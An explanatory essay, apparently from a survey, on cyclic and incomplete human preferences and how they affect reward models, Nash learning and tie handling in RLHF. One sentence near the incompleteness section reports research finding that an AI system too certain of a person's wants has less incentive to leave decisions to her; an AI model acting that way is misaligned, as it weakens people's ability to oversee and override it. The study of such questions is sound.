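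A rater could do the same. On a third of occasions she thinks mostly about accuracy and ranks the replies A, B, C. On another third she thinks about tone and ranks them B, C, A, and on the rest she thinks about length and ranks them C, A, B. Over many occasions she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. (Majorities in a group can form a cycle in the same way.) If she judges each pair on a separate occasion, she will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A in 8 of 27 passes through the three pairs on average, and the reverse cycle in 1 of 27, even though her ranking on each occasion is transitive.

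But changing rankings can't explain every pattern. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. If a rater picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold in at least 80% of her rankings, so she must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people's choices broke limits like this.

This changes the verdict on the student described above. No ranking can put a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a, so each ranking agrees with at most four of the five choices. The student's percentages for the five should therefore add up to at most 400. They add up to 410, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce the excess. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed all eight students, six were outside the limits, but only one significantly so. Tversky's own test may also have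 overstated the evidence for intransitivity, because it compared the results with the wrong statistical distribution. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations he reported was still significant.

They repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone out. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, cash gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as film rentals or coffees. One student broke the limits significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the prize set. The researchers estimated that their test would detect about 77% of violators, based on simulated violators drawn at random from all the possibilities, including very large violations. The test would presumably miss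 more people who are only slightly outside the limits.

Their data also show that counting cycles is misleading. Across the 18 students, about 11% of triples were cyclic for Tversky's gambles, 12% for the equal-value gambles and 3% for the prizes. One student produced 51 cycles in 200 triples, about as many as coin flips would produce, without significantly breaking the limits. The student who did break them significantly had only 29 cycles in the first set.

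Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but he objected to the new test because it uses only how often a person picks each option in each pair. Very different people can produce the same percentages. In one of his examples, a person answers three pairs 100 times, always according to one of three transitive rankings, as the rater above does. Another person's answers form a cycle every time, 66 times in one direction and 34 in the other. Both people pick A over B about 66% of the time, and the same is true for B over C and for C over A. Both pass the test, so a person can pass without ever giving a transitive set of answers.

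He also doubted that a person's repeated choices are independent of one another, which the test requires. If a rater arrives with a ranking in mind, she may use it all session. Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has fixed preferences during a session, transitive or not, and makes random errors. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already taken this approach to gambles like Tversky's. To estimate the error rate, researchers show each pair twice in a session. If e is the chance of an error, the two answers differ with probability

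2 × e × (1 − e)

so if 32% of answers change, the error rate is 20%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that 32% of choices changed after three days. If errors caused all of those changes, and every pair had the same error rate, a rater with a perfectly transitive ranking would still give cyclic answers to 16% of triples. A cycle rate therefore can't show whether raters' preferences are intransitive unless we also know how often they change their answers on the same pairs. For a rater who ranks A above B and B above C, cycles would also run one way four times as often as the other (12.8% against 3.2%), because one direction takes a single error, on A against C, and the other takes two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions would be equally common, because errors are rarer on pairs that are further apart.

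Later work has not settled the matter. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, attribute the conflicting conclusions to differences in how researchers model variable choices, and ask how people are transitive as well as whether they are. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambles and found that many people's most frequent choices formed the kind of cycles he predicted. This doesn't resolve the objection about changing rankings, but it makes it harder to dismiss the original results as peculiar to the eight students he tested.

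Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) looked instead at how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when they like one option much more than the other. Response times can therefore help show whether someone who picks A over B most of the time really prefers A. If every step of a cycle passes this check, errors are a poor explanation for the cycle. In two existing datasets, the researchers found that a substantial proportion of the cycles reflected intransitive preferences, and they say that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them. This is the best evidence so far that some cycles are real, although it depends on speed being a good guide to strength of preference. Speed could easily be a worse guide with chatbot replies, because response times would also include the time spent reading long answers.

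The dispute over whether a person's preferences are transitive at any one moment matters less for reward models, which give each reply one fixed score. Regenwetter and colleagues defend people's rationality by letting their rankings change, but if a rater's most frequent choices form a cycle, no fixed scores will reproduce them. This is true whether she has one cyclic preference or switches among three transitive ones.

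### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

Tversky and his critics studied choices between gambles and between people, as in hiring, and raters of chatbot replies may behave differently. A rater who spots a plain factual error has a much easier choice than someone weighing an extra 25 cents against a slightly higher chance of winning. A suitable test would use sets of three replies to the same prompt and show each rater every pair once in each order, with other work in between. With 20 sets and 50 raters, this would take 6,000 judgments and cost $3,000 at the $0.50 per judgment that Ghafouri and colleagues assume.

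Researchers have tested transitivity more in AI judges, the language models that developers increasingly use in place of human raters. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare every pair of eight summaries three times, for each of 30 documents. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to open questions. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025 and are several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

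| AI judge | Released | Task | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024 | Coherence of summaries | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Coherence of summaries | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2024 | Coherence of summaries | 2.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 2025 | Coherence of summaries | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2025 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | Long answers | 15.3% |

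The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if the judge picks B over both A and C, because the third comparison then can't produce a cycle. If they left such triples out of their percentages, a coin-flipping judge would score 33% rather than 25%. They don't report how many triples they tested, and they didn't run the test on people.

Gupta and Kumar stress that low averages hide problems with particular documents. Between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. But each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even rare cycles will appear in many documents. If the 0.8% of triples that were cyclic for Llama were scattered at random, roughly 36% of documents would have a cycle, and for coherence 33% did. Mistral's results support their point better. If its 4.1% were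 scattered at random, about 90% of documents would have a cycle, but only half did, and in the worst document 30% of triples were cyclic.

Some of these cycles may come from the order in which the replies are shown. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, and a judge that always picks the first reply would produce a cycle every time. Swapping the replies lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by nearly 2 percentage points. A human rater who always picks the reply on the left would produce the same cycles.

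Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, though not on AI outputs. Five models chose the worse of two moral violations, such as cruelty and disloyalty. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking. Only 13 sets fitted the account that Regenwetter and colleagues give of people, in which a person switches between several transitive rankings. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet averaging each model's choices over all its sets gave four of the five models a transitive ranking, which matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

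## What if each rater is consistent but the group is not?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every rater has a stable, complete and transitive ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that his novel is bad, and three raters compare a frank reply (A), a tactful one (B) and a brief one (C).

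| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Ben | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Cara | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although none of the raters has made a mistake or contradicted herself. Splitting 3,000 raters equally among these rankings would produce the same cycle.

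### Fitting scores to a cycle

A 2-to-1 majority on a single pair corresponds to a score gap of log(2), or 0.69, but no three scores can have that gap at every step of a cycle. In the best Bradley-Terry fit, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each reply won three of its six comparisons, and equal scores predict exactly three, so A, B and C all get the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split 67–33. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as if the raters had tossed coins. A model that could learn each pair's percentage separately would reach 0.64.

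When the scores are equal, reinforcement learning doesn't change how often the chatbot writes A, B and C. A slight imbalance among the raters makes the scores unequal. If 340 of 1,000 raters share Ana's ranking and 330 share each of the others, A scores about 0.013 more than B. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds of A against B by 14%. As β approaches zero, the chatbot comes to write A every time, even though 660 of the 1,000 raters prefer C to A.

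Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, considered a weak requirement for a reward model: if a majority prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply must have the higher score. They proved that when no pair is tied, scores can meet this requirement if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

The classical result about one person's preferences also applies to majorities. One reply beats another if a majority of raters prefers it. Without ties, one reply in every pair beats the other, so the group's preferences are complete and only a cycle can rule out a set of scores that matches them.

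Checking sets of three replies is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

### How likely are cycles?

Liu and colleagues simulated dividing a group of raters among the six possible rankings of three replies, with every division equally likely. About 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

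The chance rises quickly with the number of replies. If at least three raters each draw a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, the chance of finding no cycle among n replies is at most

c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They prove a similar result for the Luce model, which allows some replies to be more popular than others. Each reply has a weight. A rater picks her favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks her second choice from the remaining replies in the same way, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

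The abstract says this makes it impossible to fully align a model with human preferences through rewards, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. In the Luce model, a rater puts A above B with probability w_A/(w_A + w_B), where w_A and w_B are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(w) as the score, so a reward model could represent the whole population's preferences exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel's majority often differs from the population's. If A has twice the weight of B, two-thirds of all raters prefer A, but a panel of three will have a majority for B 26% of the time. A panel of 101 will have a majority for B less than 0.1% of the time. A larger panel helps unless all the weights are equal, in which case the population is evenly split on every pair and chance decides every majority.

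A cycle somewhere among many replies may also do little harm. If three raters rank replies at random, any given set of three replies has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic (12 of 216 combinations). Ten replies contain 120 such sets, so about 7 would be cyclic on average. Real raters agree on many things, such as that a reply should answer the question, so their rankings should produce fewer cycles than random ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles in real-world data, but their own estimates come from proofs and simulations, not from ratings of chatbot replies.

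### Why the usual method may still work

Bradley-Terry scores can rank the wrong reply first even when the group's preferences contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with five raters, two of whom rank the replies A, B, C and three of whom rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by 3 to 2, but A beats B by 5 to 0, so A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins 6. The best-fitting scores put A about 0.3 above C, which implies that 58% of raters prefer A to C, although 60% prefer C.

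In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the same five researchers (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examine why RLHF nevertheless performs well. They start from an earlier finding that Bradley-Terry scores rank replies by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. They note that developers usually have only one rater judge each pair. Every result is then 1 to 0, so ranking replies by their share of wins is the same as ranking them by how many other replies each one beat. A reply that beat all the others comes first, and if the recorded choices form a ranking, the scores reproduce it.

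The proof requires that exactly one rater judges each pair, that every pair of replies to the prompt is judged, and that the fitted model can give each reply any score. It allows different raters to judge different pairs and their combined choices to form cycles.

However, in this result, the "majority" for each pair is a single person's choice. Suppose one of the five raters in the example, chosen at random, judges each pair. C then wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the choices form a cycle the other 24% of the time. The scores match the recorded choices, but these often differ from what most raters prefer. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. Over enough of them, the recorded choices approach the group's original percentages, and A again scores highest.

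It is also unclear how many datasets meet the conditions nontrivially. Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT, whose raters ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and say they know of no rule requiring these rankings to be strict. But if a rater did rank all the replies, her comparisons could not form a cycle. In datasets where each reply appears in only one pair, the result holds trivially. RLHF may work well mostly because raters agree about the worst replies, which this theory doesn't address.

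Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, since it comes from developers saving money by collecting only one judgment per pair. For developers who collect several, they propose recording only the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This would put C on top in the example with five raters. It would still leave a three-way tie among Ana, Ben and Cara's replies, and it would treat a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote.

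### Finding hidden types of rater

Developers rarely know which raters share a ranking, and they can't find out from one comparison per rater. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same would happen if the raters held all six possible rankings in equal numbers, or if they all tossed coins. These three groups produce identical data, so hiring more raters to judge one pair each would not help developers tell them apart.

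Comparing more replies doesn't always help either. If half the raters choose according to one set of Bradley-Terry scores and the other half according to the same scores with the signs reversed, every pair splits evenly, no matter how many replies there are. The reward model then gives all the replies the same score, which doesn't show that the two halves have opposite preferences.

Asking each rater to rank all three replies would reveal the two camps, because B would be in the middle of every ranking. If all six possible rankings were equally common, B would be in the middle only a third of the time. Asking each rater to compare A with B and B with C would also work here. In the two camps, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, whereas only a third would if the six rankings were equally common. Both methods depend on knowing which answers came from the same person. A developer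 who splits rankings into separate pairs and discards the raters' identities loses that information.

Random errors make the types harder to find. Suppose there are two types of rater, each with its own scores for three replies. The five unknowns are two score gaps for each type and the share of raters who belong to the first type. Single comparisons provide only three percentages, which is too few to determine them. Rankings provide six shares that must add up to 100%, or five independent numbers, which leaves none to test whether there are two types. Rankings of four replies provide 23 independent numbers, which is enough to leave some for that test. A developer would also have to ask the same people again to distinguish raters with varied but steady rankings from people who are guessing.

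Knowing the types of rater in a group can change what a chatbot should write. Xiao and colleagues propose dividing raters into groups that each fit a single set of scores, finding the ideal mix of replies for each group, and averaging the mixes, weighted by group size. They say a good approximation is to write each reply as often as raters rank it first. The chatbot would then write A half the time, C half the time and B never for the two camps, but would write each reply a third of the time for raters split evenly among all six rankings. The percentages for every pair are the same in both cases, so no method that learns only from those percentages can get both right.

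### Training without a single score

Some researchers no longer give each reply a single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model, which takes two replies together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It can represent a group in which 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 67% prefer C to A without contradiction.

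The chatbot then learns by playing a game in which two players reply to the same prompt, and each player's score is the probability that people prefer its reply. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

In Condorcet's example, a player who always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to an opponent who always writes C. The solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. An opponent who always writes C then ties with C, beats A two-thirds of the time and beats B one-third of the time, for an average of

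(1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2

and the same is true for A and B. Any other mix can be beaten. If the player writes A 40% of the time and the others 30% each, an opponent who always writes C wins 51.7% of the time.

Nash learning does not always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single reply whenever one reply beats all the others. If A and B are the only replies and 51% of raters prefer A, the solution is to write A every time. Liu and colleagues argue that such winners are rare when there are many replies, but their argument relies on the same random rankings as before. In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which preserves some variety.

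A preference model is slow when there are many replies to choose from, because it has to read every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each reply a short list of numbers, which the model computes once. In the simplest version, reply A gets two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and reply B gets b₁ and b₂. The score for A over B is

a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

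and the usual formula turns it into a probability. If the second number is always 1, the score is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But the two numbers can also describe an arrow on a dial. If all the arrows have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from A to B, so each reply beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. With A, B and C spaced evenly around the dial, each one beats the next by about 70 to 30, and they form a cycle.

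The dial has a weakness. Suppose every rater prefers a fourth reply, D, to the other three. D's arrow would need A, B and C all to lie less than half a turn ahead, but they are spread around the whole dial. Using more numbers for each reply helps, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed quantity of numbers, some cycle leaves no room for such a winner. They therefore add the two kinds of score together:

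score for A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic part

where r_A and r_B are ordinary reward scores and the cyclic part works like the dial. D gets a high reward score, A, B and C get equal ones, and the cyclic part records the circle among them. When they train a chatbot, they begin with the ordinary scores and bring in the cyclic part gradually.

| Method | Test | Result | Where any cycles came from |
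|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Summaries, with the AI model PaLM 2 as judge | Judge preferred the best version to RLHF 59.8% of the time | A worked example with invented raters |
| General preference model (Zhang and colleagues) | RewardBench, a test of single pairs | 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry with a small model, 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one | None, since one pair can't form a cycle |
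| General preference model | Sets of three replies from UltraFeedback | 100% against 50–63% for Bradley-Terry | Researchers combined ratings on different criteria |
| Scores plus a cyclic part (Huang and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 | 1.23% improvement with a small model | Separate tests on synthetic data based on UltraFeedback |

None of these gains depends on cycles observed in people's choices. In UltraFeedback, an AI model rated replies on four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of three replies in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third, then labelled each result as a preference. This shows that their model can learn a cycle, but not that raters have cyclic preferences. On three of the four datasets they built this way, the Bradley-Terry model reached about 62% accuracy. The highest possible was 67%,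 because any set of scores must get at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the Bradley-Terry model's performance as random guessing.

The results on RewardBench are more relevant to ordinary training, although they can't be due to better handling of cycles. Several numbers may instead describe a reply better than one number does. The advantage fell from 7.4 points to 1.3 with a larger model, and both models date from 2024, so it may be even smaller for today's best systems.

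Zhang and colleagues also used their preference model to train chatbots, and an AI judge compared the chatbots' replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The new method had a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. But it also produced longer replies, and after a correction for length it did worse in 10 of the 12. In one case, the average reply grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens (word fragments). The researchers suggest that their model rewards comprehensive answers, but it could equally have learned to favour longer ones.

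Munos and colleagues say their experiment was not meant to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. Their results also depended heavily on the opponent in the training game. The best versions played against a blend of the current chatbot and the starting model. When the chatbot played only against the starting model, the judge preferred its summaries to RLHF's 14.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues report higher win rates for their chatbots than for earlier methods, but their main comparison changes both the preference model and the training procedure, so it doesn't show how much the cyclic part contributed.

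### Does a random mix satisfy anyone?

A fair objection to a chatbot that chooses among A, B and C at random is that it satisfies nobody. Ana, Ben and Cara each get their favourite reply a third of the time and their least favourite just as often, and a user who asks twice may get conflicting advice.

But with any single reply, two of the three raters would prefer the same alternative. If the chatbot always writes A, Ana gets her first choice, Cara her second and Ben his third, and both Ben and Cara would rather have C. The random mix shares good and bad outcomes equally, and no alternative would beat it in more than half of comparisons. It doesn't improve the average reply, which is still a second choice.

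Munos and colleagues argue that such a mix reflects the variety of people's preferences better than a single reply. It also changes less when the group changes slightly. If 340 raters agree with Ana and 330 with each of the others, the Nash solution is 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. A chatbot that only maximises the reward would always write A, or always B if the 340 raters agreed with Ben instead.

This defence is weaker for the two camps that rank the replies A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair is tied, so every mix is a Nash equilibrium. The model could always write B, everyone's second choice, or toss a coin between A and C, which gives each rater her last choice half the time. Which is better depends on how much each camp dislikes the other's favourite, and a record of who chose what does not show this.

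If a chatbot could tell which type of user it was talking to, it could give Ana A, Ben B and Cara C instead of using a random mix. But some choices have to be the same for everyone, such as a company's rule on whether its chatbot may endorse a politician. If the raters' preferences about such a rule form a cycle, the company must either choose at random or pick a rule that a majority would replace, unless discussion first brings the raters' rankings closer together.

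## What should a rater answer when neither output is better?

A rater can have stable preferences without cycles and still be unable to choose between two replies. She may find them equally good, she may not know enough to judge, or each reply may be better in a different respect. Neither a forced choice nor a single "tie" button records which of these reasons applies.

### Equal, unsure or incomparable

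Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to a user who asks whether her dog would have lived if she had gone to the vet sooner. If both replies say the same thing in slightly different words, the rater is indifferent and can choose at random without harm. If the replies disagree about whether the disease was treatable and the rater is not a vet, the rater is uncertain, and knowing whether it was treatable would settle the matter. If one reply is honest and the other comforting, the rater may know every relevant fact and still find them incomparable.

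Philosophers use a small-improvement test to tell equality from incomparability. Call the honest reply A and the comforting one B, and let A+ be A with a clumsy sentence removed. If A and B are equally good, A+ must be better than B, because A+ is better than A. If the rater still can't choose between A+ and B, A and B are not equally good.

The test doesn't rule out uncertainty. A rater who doesn't know whether the disease was treatable will still be unable to choose after the clumsy sentence is removed. She may also notice the improvement when she compares A+ with A, which are otherwise identical, but miss it when she compares A+ with B.

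With enough data, the test also works on forced choices. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and pick A+ over A 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A and B equal scores and A+ a score about 2.2 points higher, so raters should also pick A+ over B 90% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, equal scores can't explain the even split.

### Must a rational person rank everything?

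The mathematician Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that rationality does not require completeness. Some choices are too complex or too hypothetical for a person to reach an honest answer, and he saw nothing rational in making her answer anyway. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds on his argument and points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness.

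Scores can still be consistent with every preference such a person has, as long as her preferences are transitive. If a rater's only preference is for A+ over A, scores of 3 for A+, 2 for A and 1 for B are consistent with it, and so are scores of 2 for A+, 1 for A and 3 for B. The first set ranks honesty above comfort, and the second does the reverse. Her preferences don't support either ranking, but a fitted reward model will still rank A and B, and training will act on that ranking.

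The best-known argument for completeness is the money pump. Suppose an editor has to publish one of the three replies and holds A+. A colleague offers to swap it for B, and she has no reason to refuse because she finds neither better. He then offers her A for B, and she has no reason to refuse that either. She now holds A and would pay a penny to get A+ back, so the colleague can start again. If her ranking were complete and transitive, she would refuse at least one of the swaps.

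The usual reply is that she doesn't have to accept the swaps either. She can follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has swapped A+ for B, she will refuse to swap B for A, which stops the money pump. She would have accepted that second swap if she had started with B, so her refusal depends on what she gave up earlier. This also answers a defender of completeness who might say that she is now treating B as better than A. The money pump also gives no reason to favour one ranking over another, since any complete and transitive ranking would protect her, even one chosen at random.

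Raters who must choose are in a worse position than the editor, who can decline. Suppose a rater always picks A+ over A, but tosses a coin for each of the other two pairs, A against B and A+ against B. In a quarter of her passes through the three pairs, she will pick A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+, which is a cycle. The cycle always runs in that direction because she never picks A over A+. Some of the cycles psychologists have recorded could have arisen this way.

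Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to an AI system that learns from her, because she may reverse her choice the next time. In the type of model they study, a system that is too certain of what a person wants and takes her to be irrational has less incentive to leave decisions to her.

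### Do different values reduce to one ranking?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain where gaps in a person's preferences come from. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, which may rank them differently. She then tries to weigh the concepts against each other before deciding, which may work in some situations and fail in others. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Using a utility function means assuming that the weighing always succeeds.

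They accept that single scores have a practical advantage over a long list of comparisons, which could record every gap in a person's preferences but would give little guidance about replies that aren't on the list. They suggest compromises, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number. They would keep ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values.

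For broader systems, they propose training AI to meet the norms of its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than to match preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that such norms can be incommensurable too. A good assistant is presumably both honest and kind, so its role doesn't determine how it should answer the dog owner.

A company can settle such conflicts in its guidelines for raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply tells her to see a doctor at once because she may have depression, diabetes or a brain tumour. Another also recommends a doctor but adds that she will soon feel better, and a third assures her that she is healthy and needs sleep. The best reply depends on how the rater ranks accuracy, referral to experts and calming the user. If the company's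 guidelines put accuracy first, the rater can answer without a personal preference. That answer is useful for training, but it is evidence of the company's priorities rather than the rater's.

### What people do when they may decline

Economists disagree about whether choices can reveal that someone is unable to compare two options. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by a person's choices. *Are preferences incomplete?* holds that choices can't directly reveal an inability to compare, so its experiment lets people keep their options open.

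Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used a similar design, in effect a small-improvement test with money. People chose between a lottery and a sure amount of cash. They could commit immediately and receive slightly larger prizes, or give up the increase and decide a week later. Someone who is indifferent should commit, because either option with larger prizes beats both options without them. Because enough people waited, the researchers concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But a person may also wait because she expects to learn something or change her mind during the week, even if she can compare the options today.

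*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. In two experiments, participants saw all 26 possible sets of two or more headsets from a range of five. One group had to choose from every set. The other could defer by answering "I'm not choosing now", at a possible cost of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the sets.

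The researchers counted a participant as consistent if the choices she did make contained no reversals or cycles. They also gave everyone a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

| Participants, both experiments | Consistent when forced to choose | Consistent when free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

The difference across all participants was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. A simple explanation for it is that people who skip questions have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same sets. Almost none of the simulated people who answered everything were consistent, compared with about 10% of those who skipped the sets that real participants had skipped. Subtracting these rates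 leaves consistency rates of 61% for people free to defer and 57% for people forced to choose, so the advantage shrinks from 14 points to 4.

The results for indecisive people are more convincing, because a 31-point difference is harder to explain this way. Part of the difference may still come from skipped questions, since people who deferred tended to be more indecisive.

Some people also deferred for reasons unrelated to hard comparisons. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred even when they were offered only one headset. The researchers excluded them, and report that the main results are stronger with them included. Participants in that experiment knew they could try the headsets on before their final choice, so waiting gave them information. Deferral alone can't show whether a gap in someone's preferences comes from missing information, which the economist Amartya Sen called "tentative",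 or from an unresolved conflict of values, which he called "assertive".

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also ran a third experiment, which was closer to a rater's job because participants compared only two lotteries at a time. Overall, people who could defer were no more consistent than people who had to choose, although those who did defer were more consistent than both the rest of their group and the people forced to choose. The case for letting raters defer is therefore weaker for pairwise comparisons than the headset results suggest. The incentives also differ, because deferring could cost these participants money, whereas a rater paid per judgment would save time by clicking "cannot say".

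### What a forced answer costs

Early RLHF experiments gave raters more options than many later datasets do. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and could pick one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers split an "equally good" answer evenly between the clips and discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare. Drago and colleagues report that discarding such pairs is still common. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no option for a tie.

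Arena lets visitors answer "tie" or "both are bad". A Bradley-Terry model can treat a tie as half a win for each reply, but it can't represent "both are bad", because the score gap is zero whether the two replies are equally bad or equally good.

Suppose 45% of raters prefer A, 15% prefer B and 40% see a tie. The fitted score depends heavily on how the ties are handled. The last column assumes that the chatbot was equally likely to write A or B before training and that β is 0.1.

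| Treatment of the 40% | Share for A | Score gap, A minus B | Odds of A against B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters must choose and toss a coin | 65% | 0.62 | About 490 to 1 |
| The developer drops their answers | 75% | 1.10 | About 59,000 to 1 |
| Raters must choose and all pick B because it is longer | 45% | −0.20 | About 1 to 7 |

Dropping ties discards the fact that many raters saw no difference. If 3% preferred A, 1% preferred B and 96% saw a tie, dropping the ties would give A 75% and a gap of 1.10. If the undecided raters tossed coins instead, A would get 51% and a gap of 0.04, which better summarizes what the group thinks. But raters who are forced to choose may not choose at random. If the undecided raters share a habit, such as picking the longer reply, they can reverse the result.

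### Giving ties their own probability

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, keep the ties and fit them directly. They use a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability of B over A has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameter θ, which is at least 1, controls how common ties are. When θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. With a larger θ, A's score must exceed B's by more than log(θ) for a rater to pick A more than half the time.

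The formula fits the example exactly when θ is about 2.6 and the score gap is 0.77. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that if raters follow this formula but must break ties by coin toss, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit underestimates every nonzero gap. In the example, it gives 0.62 instead of 0.77.

They also propose a correction for datasets that never offered a tie. The developer assumes a value of θ and uses it to estimate the true gap from each fitted one. With θ at 5, this raised the accuracy of a very small language model on Anthropic's comparisons from 53% to 60%. With a larger but still small model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's replies 56% and 54% of the time, excluding ties. The gains are modest, and the method relies on raters choosing at random when they see a tie.

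The researchers had no human data with ties, so they asked two AI models whether the replies in each of Anthropic's pairs were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model found 847 ties and the other 3,553. Training with the ties formula helped most when the researchers made tied pairs a large share of the data, so the benefit on the full dataset would probably be small. The AI models could answer only yes or no, so "no" was the correct answer both for incomparable pairs and for pairs with a clear winner.

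A rater with a "tie" button might well use it for incomparable pairs. The formula would then give the honest and comforting replies nearly equal scores. It would also predict that a small improvement to either reply makes it the favourite, but in the small-improvement test, the improved reply is still not preferred to the other.

### A separate answer for "incomparable"

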